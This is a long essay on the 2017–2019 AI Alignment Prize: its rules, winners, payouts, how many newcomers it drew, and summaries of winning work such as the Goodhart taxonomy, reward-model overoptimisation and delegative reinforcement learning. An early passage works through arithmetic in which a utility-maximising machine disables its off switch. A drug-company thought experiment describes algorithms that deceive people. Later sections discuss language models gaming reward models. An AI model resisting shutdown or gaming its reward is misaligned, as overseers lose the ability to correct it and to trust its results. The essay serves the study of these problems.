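# The AI Alignment Prize and newcomers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, 2017–2019

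## Alignment research in 2017 and the people outside it

AI alignment is the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend. Between November 2017 and January 2019, the AI Alignment Prize paid for writing on this problem in a four-round contest that anyone could enter by posting their work online. In the same period, the discussion site LessWrong relaunched, and its team opened a second site, the Alignment Forum, for technical work on alignment. The prize and the sites gave people without research jobs a way to show their ideas to specialists. A list of winners is not enough to establish whether open calls like this bring new people into a young field and keep them there, or mostly reward people who were already in it.

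In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) described the subject as ways to ensure that AI smarter than people will have goals in line with humanity's. They excluded work on the dangers of existing machine-learning systems unless it bore on those future machines. Nobody in 2017 could experiment on a machine smarter than a person, so this scope favoured conceptual work, which relies on definitions, arguments, taxonomies or proofs rather than experiments on trained models. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours took a similar view of the field in *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*, which lists philosophy, computer science and mathematics as the disciplines with the main research opportunities.

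Some alignment research was experimental. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* treats as a landmark, set out safety problems that machine-learning researchers could study in existing systems. Unlike conceptual work, which needed time and a good idea, this research required computing power and programming skill.

### A question for pencil and paper

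A few technical terms recur in this literature. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, whether a person, a firm or a program. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what will happen, it calculates each action's expected utility by multiplying each outcome's number by that outcome's probability and adding up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. A policy is the rule that links each situation to an action, and two agents with the same goal may follow different policies.

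Reinforcement learning trains a policy by having a program try actions, giving it a number (the reward) after them, and gradually shifting it towards the actions that bring more reward. In a 2017 profile of the alignment problem for 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin gave the example of a program that learned to play Atari games from the score alone. The score in a game is more or less what the programmers care about, but for most other tasks somebody has to choose a number to stand in for what people want. The policy that earns the highest number may then be one nobody would have approved.

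Wiblin illustrated the danger with a thought experiment about a drug company. The company's algorithms design and test new compounds better than its staff do, so it gives them more and more freedom. It then sets them the goal of reducing the incidence of cancer. They produce a drug that prevents cancer in early tests and comes into universal use. Years later, a toxin in the drug kills everyone who has taken it, before they are old enough to develop cancer. The algorithms had found the compound that brought cancer closest to zero, and had combined the toxin with a helpful drug so that people would take it. Wiblin presented the example as highly simplified. It shows that a literal goal can differ from the intended one, but it is not evidence of how likely such an outcome is.

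Some questions about such machines can be answered with a few lines of arithmetic. One is whether a machine with a fixed goal would let its owner switch it off. Suppose a cleaning machine gets a utility of 10 if it finishes its work and 0 if it is switched off first, and its owner will press the switch with probability 0.5. If the machine leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it disables the switch, which reduces its utility by 1, it is certain to finish and gets 10 − 1 = 9. A machine that maximises expected utility therefore disables the switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of staying on.

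An obvious fix is to reward the machine for being shut down. If its utility rises by 10 whenever the owner presses the switch, leaving the switch alone is worth 10 and disabling it is worth 9, so the machine no longer resists. But it also gains nothing from a working switch. If a wire comes loose and mending it would lower the machine's utility by 1, the machine will leave it loose. If it builds a helper machine, it has no reason to give the helper a switch. The reward also has to be the right size. If it is 12, a certain shutdown is worth 12 and leaving the switch alone is worth 11, so the machine does better by provoking its owner into pressing the switch.

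The repair fails to secure what researchers call corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown. *Corrigibility* is also the title of a 2015 paper that MIRI's *Our Team* page credits chiefly to Nate Soares, a former Google software engineer who became president of the institute. One commenter on the prize announcement recalled a talk that had recommended the paper as a good starting point for newcomers to alignment. He had begun to generalise its method, and he posted a draft for comment within the first week. He wrote that a later version handled the shutdown of helper machines better. Taking part required some mathematics and knowledge of what others had already tried, but no laboratory or employer.

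### Who worked on the problem

Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working directly on making AI safe, and that spending on this work would total $9 million in 2017. Over 100 times as much went into speeding up AI development. 80,000 Hours put total funding for safety work at well under $10 million a year.

The research groups were tiny. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), the largest technical group had 7 research fellows at the end of 2016. Google DeepMind was probably second, with the equivalent of 3 or 4 full-time researchers, most of whom had only just arrived, and OpenAI and Google Brain had between 0.5 and 1.5. These four groups, among the best known, had roughly a dozen researchers in total. The article also counted more than 50 organisations with some explicit AI safety programme in 2016, many of them small academic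 projects on temporary grants. It reported that spending rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to about $6.6 million in 2016, and gave $10.5 million as a very loose guess for 2017.

All these counts depend on who qualifies. AI Impacts left out people who studied the verification or transparency of software for other reasons, though some of their work may have been just as relevant. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents now do technical work and 500 do non-technical work. Its revised method gives higher figures for the early years than the 2022 analysis did. "Fewer than 100" is therefore best read as the impression of well-informed people at the time. Still, on any of these estimates, a LessWrong reader in 2017 could plausibly have known most of the field by name.

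The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group with 7 fellows, was a non-profit in Berkeley. Its programme, agent foundations, is a mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and decide, including how it could reason about itself. AI Impacts noted that the programme put little emphasis on deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI. MIRI posted much of its work in progress on its own web forum and did not always turn it into papers, which made the state of the research hard for outsiders to follow.

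The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked, focused mostly on broad strategic questions about how the arrival of very capable AI might go and what governments and laboratories should do beforehand. It also did some technical research. The Foundational Research Institute studied ways to prevent suffering on a vast scale in the far future, and several of its questions concerned decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose.

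The youngest of the four was the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell launched at Berkeley in 2016. Its researchers took a different approach to the shutdown question, proposing a machine that has no fixed goal and learns people's preferences from their behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to accept being switched off, because the owner's decision to press the switch is evidence that carrying on would be a mistake. The argument weakens if the machine starts with badly wrong assumptions about human values. If it assigns zero probability to the owner's true wishes, it will never learn them, however many times the owner tries to switch it off.

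### The organisers and their premise

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev organised the prize and helped to judge it. From the public record, neither appears to have had a job in alignment research at the time. They presented the contest as independent of any organisation.

Mowshowitz first became known as a player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. Magic.gg (2007) lists him as a member of the game's Hall of Fame and the winner of the 2001 Pro Tour in Tokyo. In *Bet on it*, an interview with Patrick McKenzie, he said he went from Magic to sports betting, then to MetaMed, a personalised-medicine company that he helped found and that failed, then to the trading firm Jane Street, and then traded cryptocurrency for about a year. He gave no dates for the last two, so his occupation in November 2017 is uncertain. He kept a blog on rationality and said he had worried about existential risk from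 AI since about 2007. Slepnev was a LessWrong regular under the name cousin_it. Some of his early comments refer to an argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI. The announcement does not mention Slepnev's employment in 2017.

Paul Christiano, who funded the prize and had the final say over awards, was an alignment researcher at OpenAI, which was then a research laboratory with $1 billion in pledged donations. Wiblin cited him as an example to readers. Christiano had been an outstanding mathematics student, had moved to Berkeley to learn about AI safety, and had published on learning theory while writing about safety independently, before OpenAI offered him a job. He had therefore entered the field partly through independent writing, though few bloggers had comparable mathematical training.

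The organisers thought that amateurs as well as professionals could contribute to alignment research. Because few people had looked at the problem, they believed that much of the easy work remained undone and that some of it was within reach of people with no training in the field. They also thought that good ideas often came from people writing on their own sites, whom others overlooked because journals had more prestige.

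Wiblin's profile supports the first step almost word for word. He told readers that the easiest and most useful discoveries were still available because so little effort had been spent so far. He was much more guarded about the second step. He wrote that few people were able to do this kind of technical research, and suggested that a good candidate would be capable of finishing a doctorate at one of the top 20 programmes in computer science or a similar subject, even if they had never started one. He saw more room in strategy, where so little had been written that a single paper could be a large contribution. He also conceded that the whole problem might be very hard, and that work done decades before the relevant machines could become obsolete if engineers built them by other methods. He answered that the solution might need a series of insights, each depending on the last, so starting early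 would help even if the machines were distant.

Wiblin described a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers, and Timelines Wiki records that people who had grown rich on cryptocurrency made a number of donations to MIRI in 2017. A cash prize therefore made sense mainly as a way to find people, though it could fail to do so. In the comments under the announcement, one reader asked what chance outsiders had of contributing something useful if professionals were submitting too. Another, whose job was alignment research, wondered whether to stay out and leave the field to new people. Mowshowitz and Slepnev urged experts to enter, which improved their odds of getting good work but gave up the easiest way of reserving the money for newcomers.

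### What would count as success

A newcomer is someone who had neither paid alignment work nor a reputation in the field when they first entered the contest or posted. An established researcher already had at least one of these. An unaffiliated person has no position at an organisation that does alignment research. A mathematician who leaves MIRI and keeps publishing from home is unaffiliated but not a newcomer, so counting every unaffiliated winner as a newcomer would overstate how open the contest was.

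Success also has to mean something more lasting than winning prize money. A durable researcher is someone whose main work was still alignment research at least five years after their first entry or post. The threshold is arbitrary, but it distinguishes a career from a brief interest, and enough time has passed to apply it.

In a hypothetical case, Anna, a physics student with no link to the field, wins an award in 2018 for an essay on corrigibility, and in 2024 she works full time at an alignment organisation. She may have drafted the essay and accepted a doctoral place with a supervisor who works on alignment before she heard of the contest. The prize then brought her some money and perhaps an earlier publication date. Or she may have accepted a job at a bank, written the essay only because of the deadline, and turned the job down after the judges praised it. Her entry and later career look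 the same in both versions, but the prize led her to become a researcher only in the second.

The essay in the second version is counterfactual work, meaning work that would not have been done, or not at that time, without the prize or the forum. If the contest moved the essay forward by six months in the first version, that also counts, but much less. Overall, the first version shows a selection effect, in which a contest's winners do well later because it picked people who would have done well anyway.

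A prize can build an impressive record just by selecting people who were already likely to become researchers. Suppose forty people enter. Ten have enough talent and interest that each has a 50% chance of becoming an alignment researcher whether or not they win, while each of the other thirty has a one-in-thirty chance. If the judges choose exactly those ten, one would expect five of the ten winners and one of the thirty losers to be working in the field some years later, though the prize contributed nothing to the difference.

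Counting winners can also understate the prize's influence. An entrant who wins nothing may receive useful criticism, meet a collaborator and stay in the field for a decade, but the count would miss her. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what people had planned before they entered, what they say changed their minds, and what happened to similar people who lost or never took part.

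## The prize's records: rules, entries and awards in four rounds

Almost everything known about who won the prize comes from a few posts the organisers published on LessWrong between November 2017 and January 2019, and from the comments on those posts. The organisers named every winner and every amount, but they gave affiliations only for the first two rounds and published very little about the people who lost.

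### The rules and how they changed

For the first round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev asked for work with novel ideas about AI alignment, first published online between 3 November and 31 December 2017. Entries could be any length, and entrants submitted a link in the comments or by email. The organisers promised to divide $5,000 among one to five winners, with at least $2,500 for first place, $1,000 for second and $500 for each other winner. They gave no scoring scheme, and said that the judging would be subjective and that Christiano would make the final decision.

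The organisers opened the contest further in their answers to readers' questions. Teams could enter, and a shared Google document counted as published. A paper arguing that alignment was less of a problem than people thought could qualify. Someone with many ideas could submit them all, preferably as one package, but could win only once in the round. Even so, some readers misjudged what the organisers wanted. After the first results, the LessWrong user Qiaochu_Yuan wrote that it had not occurred to him that a blog post would count, and he might otherwise have entered.

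The organisers also offered feedback on early entries so that people could improve them before the deadline. This partly offset a weakness in the design that one commenter pointed out. Later entrants could build on ideas posted early, so anyone who wanted to win had a reason to wait. The commenter suggested that Christiano give credit to an early entry when a rival built on it, but the organisers never wrote such a rule. Late entrants usually got no feedback. Berick Cook, who submitted just before the first deadline, received comments only when he asked for them after the results.

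Slepnev wrote many of these emails and found he was mostly repeating one point, which he set out in January 2018 in *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research*. He compared alignment to building a bridge from one bank of a river. Researchers have mathematics and computer science on their own side. On the far side are desire, empathy and respect, which would be useful parts, but nobody knows how they work inside. A plan that starts by giving the machine empathy therefore assumes the hardest part is already done. He thought training a neural network to imitate human values had the same flaw, because an imitation can pass many tests and still behave differently in an untested case.

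In a comment on that post, one of the organisers said he judged a text by whether it advanced his understanding of alignment. He suggested telling contestants to move the frontier of understanding by an inch instead of trying to solve the whole problem. This is a sensible standard for a research prize, but it favours people who already know where the frontier is. A newcomer could write something clear that seemed original to them but that specialists had settled years before.

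The second round kept the same rules and raised the minimum pool to $10,000, with at least $5,000 for first place. For the third, the organisers accepted anything first posted since 1 January 2018 that nobody had entered before, which let in work that had missed the previous deadline. They had already been flexible about dates in the second round, when Slepnev accepted a paper by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger even though Turchin had told him that the preprint went online in December 2017, before that round opened.

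Entries had fallen by the fourth round, and the organisers thought that two and a half months might be too short, so they kept it open from 15 July to 31 December 2018. They also limited each participant to one entry, which could have several parts, because people had previously sent lists of pieces on different topics. In the second round, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, had offered four posts and asked the judges to choose among them, and Slepnev accepted all four as a single entry. Garrabrant then won second prize for a group of posts that the organisers considered small steps individually but a sizeable contribution together. Judging people on a whole round's output helped those who could write about alignment full time.

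No round required that the prize had caused the work. When the second round's first prize went to a 67-page academic paper, a reader objected that the paper was already under way and would have appeared anyway. Someone, apparently an organiser, replied that the rules made no such distinction and asked how anyone could phrase one. Another reply was probably from Christiano, since its writer said he would keep any money saved. He wanted people who did good alignment work to have plenty of money, and he thought such a test would push every winner to claim that the prize had made the difference. An award is therefore evidence that the judges valued a piece of work, but not that the prize led to it.

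### Entries, winners and money

The table draws on the four results posts. Slepnev posted the first round's results in 2018 under his username, cousin_it, in *Announcement*. Mowshowitz and Slepnev posted the second round's results in April 2018, the third's in July 2018 and the fourth's in January 2019, the last in *Announcement*. FRI stands for the Foundational Research Institute, FHI for the Future of Humanity Institute and ANU for the Australian National University.

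| Round | First published | Minimum pool | Paid | Entries | Awards | Winners, with stated affiliation and amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 Nov–31 Dec 2017 | $5,000 | $15,000 | over 40 | 6 | Scott Garrabrant (MIRI), $5,000; Tobias Baumann (FRI), $2,000; Vanessa Kosoy (MIRI), $2,000; John Maxwell (unaffiliated), $2,000; Alex Mennen (unaffiliated), $2,000; Caspar Oesterheld (FRI), $2,000 |
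| 2 | 15 Jan–31 Mar 2018 | $10,000 | $15,000 | 37 | 5 | Tom Everitt (ANU and DeepMind) and Marcus Hutter (ANU), $5,000 together; Scott Garrabrant (MIRI), $4,000; Stuart Armstrong (FHI), $3,000; Vanessa Kosoy (MIRI), $2,000; Alex Zhu (unaffiliated), $1,000 |
| 3 | 1 Jan–30 Jun 2018 | $10,000 | $10,000 | from 12 participants | 2 | Vanessa Kosoy, $7,500; Alexander Turner, $2,500 (no affiliations stated) |
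| 4 | 15 Jul–31 Dec 2018 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 10 | 4 | Alexander Turner, $7,500; Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, $7,500 together; Ryan Carey, $2,500; Wei Dai, $2,500 (no affiliations stated) |

The payments add up to $15,000 + $15,000 + $10,000 + $20,000 = $60,000. LessWrong's wiki page *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* lists the same four amounts but gives the total as $50,000. Earlier wording in the page's edit history has the same total, so this looks like an addition error that later editors didn't correct. The page also gives 6, 5, 2 and 4 as the numbers of people who won, but those are the numbers of awards, two of which went to pairs of authors.

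Christiano committed at least $35,000 over the four rounds and paid $60,000. The organisers tripled the first round's pool because they were so pleased with the entries, and named six winners although the rules allowed at most five. Every round except the third paid more than its minimum.

As the number of entries fell, a larger share of them won. Less than 15% won in the first round (6 of more than 40), 13.5% in the second (5 of 37), 17% in the third (2 of 12) and 40% in the fourth (4 of 10). The average prize money per entry rose faster, from less than $375 in the first round to about $405 in the second, $833 in the third and $2,000 in the fourth.

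These rates are rough because the organisers reported entries in the first two rounds and participants in the third. In the second round, Oesterheld submitted three pieces on decision theory in one comment, and Johannes Treutlein submitted four. If the organisers counted each piece as an entry, the 37 entries came from far fewer people, each person's chance of an award was better than 13.5%, and the drop to 12 participants was less steep than it looks. The last two rounds are easier to compare because the limit of one entry each makes ten entries roughly equal to ten participants or teams.

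An average also doesn't show how much stronger some entrants were than others. Seventeen awards went to 14 people. Garrabrant and Kosoy won three times each, counting the award that Garrabrant shared with Demski, and Turner won twice. Nobody else won more than once. The one-win limit applied only within a round, so previous winners could enter again. Kosoy received $11,500 and Turner $10,000. Garrabrant won $9,000 alone and shared another $7,500, and the organisers did not report how he and Demski divided it. The eight awards that these three people won or shared came to $38,000, or 63% of the money.

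### How much went to people outside organisations

In the first two rounds, the organisers labelled three winners, Maxwell, Mennen and Zhu, as unaffiliated. They won $5,000 of the $30,000 paid, with $4,000 coming in the first round and $1,000 in the second. MIRI's two winners, Garrabrant and Kosoy, received $13,000 between them. Everitt and Hutter received a $5,000 award, the two FRI winners received $4,000 between them, and Armstrong at FHI received $3,000.

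For the later rounds, each winner's position has to be inferred from other evidence. Garrabrant and Kosoy had MIRI labels in both earlier rounds. If they kept their posts, as seems reasonable to assume, MIRI researchers won or shared awards worth at least $28,000, or 47% of all the money paid. Turner and Wei Dai are the most likely outsiders. Adding Turner's $10,000 and Wei Dai's $2,500 to the first $5,000 gives $17,500, or 29% of the $60,000 total.

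More than half of that $17,500 is Turner's, so his position matters most. In the comments on the final results, a commenter who also worked on LessWrong counted 16 awards and concluded that every winner either worked on alignment full time or had enough financial support to give it their full attention. Turner, who was plainly an outsider during the third round, replied that he had been researching computational molecule design and finishing coursework at the time. He had worked on his winning idea in his spare time, probably for five to ten hours a week, and had developed it for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

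By the fourth round Turner had closer ties to the field. In August 2018 CHAI (2018) listed him among its own participants at a workshop for research interns, and CHAI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (2019) named him as a past intern. Each intern had a doctoral student as a mentor. Turner entered his second winning piece in a round that opened in July 2018, so he wrote it during the internship or soon after. Yet he was still a student without a permanent job in alignment. In the same exchange about the final results, he said he had no research funding during the school year and spent some of his time as a teaching assistant. More than two years later, the podcast AXRP (2021) still introduced him as a graduate student at Oregon State University.

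The same CHAI workshop notice also lists Mennen and Zhu under MIRI, seven months after Mennen's award and four months after Zhu's. This does not contradict the organisers' label, which described the two men when they won. But Mennen already had some connection to the field by then. When asked where one of his winning ideas had come from, he recalled thinking of it during AI Summer Fellows 2017, a programme held before the prize existed.

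Wei Dai had been prominent in LessWrong's discussions of decision theory for years, so he can count as unaffiliated but hardly as a newcomer. Carey's position in late 2018 is unclear from the prize's records, so a share that includes him is an upper limit. The share changes with the definition as follows.

| Who counts as an outsider | Money won | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Winners whom the organisers labelled unaffiliated, rounds 1 and 2 only | $5,000 of $30,000 | 17% |
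| The same three, plus Turner and Wei Dai | $17,500 of $60,000 | 29% |
| The same five, plus Carey | $20,000 of $60,000 | 33% |
| Maxwell, Mennen, Zhu, Wei Dai and Turner's first award, leaving out the one after his internship began | $10,000 of $60,000 | 17% |
| Possible newcomers: Maxwell, Mennen, Zhu and both of Turner's awards | $15,000 of $60,000 | 25% |

The two FRI winners count as insiders throughout, though the institute's main concern was suffering in the far future. Anyone who considers FRI outside alignment research would add $4,000 to each row.

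The last row comes closest to showing whether the contest rewarded newcomers. It counts Turner as a possible newcomer despite his internship, because he applied for it with work that he also entered for the prize. Possible newcomers won a quarter of the money, a respectable share for people with no standing in a field, but two-thirds of that went to Turner. The others won $5,000 in total, all of it in the first two rounds.

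### The missing entrants

After the first round, Cook asked for a list of links to every entry. Slepnev, replying as cousin_it, declined. He called his view "a bit contentious" and said that much of the prize's value came from drawing attention only to the winners. Roland Pihlakas, another entrant, proposed publishing everything with clear labels so that readers could decide what to take further. Cook came to agree with Slepnev.

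The choice made sense for a prize that could offer little besides attention and a few thousand dollars. But it left most of the losing entries out of the records, and the organisers never published entrants' backgrounds, so newcomers' success rate can't be compared with that of professionals. In the first round, two awards went to unaffiliated people and four to people at organisations. The published figures fit both a large gap between the groups and almost none. If 30 of the 40 entries came from unaffiliated people, about 7% of them won, against 40% of the professionals. If only 15 did, the rates were 13% and 16%.

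Some of the losing work can still be found because entrants could submit in public. The comments under the first announcement contain about twenty submissions, roughly half of the round's total. Three of them, by Garrabrant, Maxwell and Oesterheld, won. The others include a draft on the mathematics of shutdown and a proposal to raise moral machines in a simulated world. These public submissions are not a random sample, because they exclude work sent only by email.

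## The winning entries by established researchers

Twelve of the 17 awards went to people who already worked on alignment or had a reputation in it, if Ryan Carey counts. Their entries were conceptual work: a taxonomy, theorems about simplified agents, proposals for changing an AI's goals, and surveys of the whole problem. The judges explained each choice in a sentence or two in the first three rounds but gave no reasons in the fourth.

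### Four ways for a measure to fail

Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which won first prize in the first round, split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the rule that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. For example, a school that pays teachers according to test scores may get higher scores without more learning. In each mechanism, someone optimises a proxy for a goal they cannot observe directly. The proxy is something measurable that has so far correlated with the goal.

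Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a funder gives each research proposal a score equal to its true value plus a random error. Value and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected value of a proposal is then its score multiplied by the share of the variation in scores that comes from value:

expected value = score × variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of error)

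A proposal that scores 4 has an expected value of 4 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 2, so half of its lead over the average is luck. If the error had a variance of 3, the expected value would be only 1. The funder should still choose the highest score, because a proposal that scores 4 is worth more on average than one that scores 3, but should expect its value to be lower than its score. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) called this effect the most fundamental of the four, since every inexact measure produces it.

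Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy outside the range in which anyone has checked it. The rule linking it to the goal may always have been too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or the world may work differently outside that range. For example, wind speed changes with height in a regular way near the ground, but the pattern breaks above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Under extremal Goodhart, a very high score can be worse than a moderate one, whereas simple noise only makes a high score less impressive than it looks.

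In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' marks, for example, raises the marks without improving the pupils' learning. Choosing the pupils who already have the best marks does not cause this failure, because it does not change the link between marks and learning. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant gave the example of British officials in colonial India who supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, after which people bred cobras to collect it.

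The judges liked how the post reorganised ideas that most readers already half knew. cousin_it wrote in the results that "breaking it down in this new way seems very valuable". The post made the small advance that the organisers had asked for, and readers could use the result immediately, though it offered no new theorem or method for building anything.

In *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critic soon objected that the "adversarial" category was too broad to be useful. The critic also wrote that the regressional effect did not seem to be what the original law was about, and that a definition wide enough to include it would include a great deal else. Three of the types have statistical definitions while the adversarial type depends on the presence of agents, which the critic also noticed but worried about less on reflection.

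The 2018 paper addresses some of this. Garrabrant announced it in MIRI's *New paper* (2018), which credits David Manheim with helping to write up the taxonomy in more detail. Manheim later explained in the prize comments that he had wanted to clear up what he saw as a confusion about the causal and adversarial types. The paper divides the adversarial type into several cases, including one in which an agent manipulates a measure that somebody else has chosen and another in which an agent finds an unwanted way to earn an incentive offered by a regulator. It also divides causal failures by whether the person intervenes on the measure itself, on a link between the goal and the measure, or on a common cause of both.

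Manheim and Garrabrant mostly conceded the point about the breadth of the term. They wrote that their categories do not match what Goodhart and others originally discussed, because nobody had stated those ideas formally. They also left out most of what Manheim wanted to say about AI. He published it separately, partly because the two had trouble agreeing on it and partly because he wanted the paper to reach readers outside the field.

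### Testing the taxonomy on language models

The taxonomy's most substantial use came four years later, in work on training language models from human judgements. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model is a proxy for people's preferences, the language model may learn to produce answers that score highly but that people would not like.

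Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this goes wrong. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they treated the scores from a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) as the truth. They used its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers to train and check smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised against the small models and measured how the score from the large model changed.

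They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, which takes n answers from the language model and keeps the one that the small reward model rates highest. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and defined d as its square root. For best-of-n, the true score followed the formula d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the reward model. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score rises to 1.25 at d = 2.5, then falls back to its starting value at d = 5.

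Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after looking at values of n up to 1,000, and then found that it still held at 60,000.

They also used Garrabrant's categories to interpret the curve. If the small model's only fault were well-behaved noise like that in the funding example, the true score would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never fall. It did fall, so noise of that kind could not be the only cause. They attributed the early shortfall, which α captures, to regressional Goodhart, and expected extremal Goodhart to account for most of the later decline, which β captures. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length and the language model ends up writing answers far longer than anyone wants.

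Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that collecting new judgements and retraining the reward model during the process would reduce the decline but would not affect the part of the loss that α captures.

The experiment doesn't confirm all four categories, though. Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data, so the curve cannot separate the two. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the adversarial type went untested. They warned that more capable systems might not follow the same pattern. The link between β and extremal Goodhart was also an interpretation of the curve, since they did not measure the mechanism separately.

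Gao and colleagues had varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposed one. In its model, the best achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the KL divergence that the developers allow, whichever is smaller. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million doubles the logarithm, so it justifies only about twice as much divergence and gives about 1.4 times the improvement.

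Aouad and colleagues tested the role of the data using up to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of truth. The law explained between 97% and 99% of the variation. They cite Manheim and Garrabrant for the general danger, but their explanation is based on how much information the comparisons contain. A developer can use it to decide when to stop optimising without determining which kind of Goodhart effect is at work.

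Researchers in 2026 still cite the taxonomy, but they use it to different degrees. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) uses the four types to separate harmless drift in a proxy from optimisation that seeks out the proxy's faults. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), which is about AI systems that exploit gaps in regulations, cites the taxonomy only as a reference for Goodhart's law. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), which is about AI systems that promise to follow instructions about how to work and then don't, presents its main theorem as a case of regressional Goodhart, in which the correlation between reward and usefulness breaks down at the optimum. That stretches the term, since in Garrabrant's simplest case the highest score remains the best choice.

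### Agents that ask for help or hold back

Vanessa Kosoy won her first two awards for mathematics. In the first round, the judges chose her posts on delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent can pass a decision to an adviser. MIRI listed two of them in its newsletter. One gives a more exact guarantee for the method, and the other explains why the method fails in arbitrary environments.

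The method deals with mistakes that can't be undone. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the problem with two actions, a and b. In one world, action a earns 1 in every round, but an agent that takes action b even once gets 0 forever. In another world, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in risks getting 0 forever whichever action it tries first. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent that picks one action by a coin toss and sticks to it will earn about 500 less on average than one that knows the world.

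This shortfall against the best possible policy is called regret. Most theorems in the field guarantee that an agent's average regret per round will shrink towards zero as it learns. They assume either that the world contains no traps or that the agent can start afresh after falling into one. Kosoy pointed out that neither assumption suits surgery or the control of a spacecraft.

Her solution adds an adviser who never takes an action that leads into a trap and who, in every situation, has at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action. In the example with two actions, the agent needs to delegate only once, because the adviser will choose the safe action and the agent can copy it from then on.

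In the general case the agent keeps a list of hypotheses, each describing how the world might work and how the adviser might behave. It picks one at random, favoring likelier ones, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe under all of them, and the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it delegates, watches what the adviser does, and updates its probabilities. It drops any hypothesis that has become too unlikely, and after a while it picks a hypothesis again.

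Under the theorem, both the regret and the number of delegations stay small. Let H be roughly the number of future rounds the agent cares about. The average regret per round is at most proportional to 1 ÷ H^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows in proportion to H^(1/4). Leaving out the constants, an agent that cares about 10,000 rounds has an average regret of 0.1 and delegates 10 times. For 100 million rounds, the figures are 0.01 and 100. Delegating every time would not guarantee low regret, because an adviser who picks at random among safe actions may meet both conditions on the adviser while earning very little.

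However, the constants are a serious limitation. The bound on regret also includes the number of hypotheses raised to the power of 1.5, which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. Average regret can never exceed 1, so even if every other factor were 1, the agent would need a time horizon of more than a trillion rounds before the bound became informative. An agent may do much better in practice than the worst-case bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Kosoy also noted that her analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and that someone must set the algorithm's parameters in advance for a particular time horizon.

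Earlier work placed stricter conditions on the adviser. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the adviser knew the world and the goal, while the agent knew neither. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, from October 2017, dropped the requirement that the best action be the adviser's most likely choice, but let the agent observe the reward directly. The new conditions are still demanding, since a human adviser who occasionally makes a fatal mistake does not meet the first.

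Michael Cohen raised a different objection in a comment on Kosoy's forum post. He thought the result applied only to ergodic environments, in which an agent can always return to an earlier state. Such environments have no traps, so the result would have lost most of its interest. But the assumption he quoted requires only that the agent can reach every state from the starting point. This allows traps, which an agent can enter but not leave, so the objection seems to rest on a misreading.

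The judges called it "obviously important" to prove performance bounds for agents that learn goals from each other. This describes the earlier version better than the winning one, in which the agent can already see its reward, so the judges were evidently rewarding the general approach and the standard of proof. MIRI's *New paper* (2019) reports that Kosoy was to present the work at a safety workshop at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

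Her second award was for *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of a world in which the agent's action determines the probabilities of the next state. The post builds on quantilisation, a way of limiting how hard an agent optimises. A quantiliser starts with a trusted source of actions, such as the things a person might do, ranks the actions by expected reward, and chooses one at random from the best fraction.

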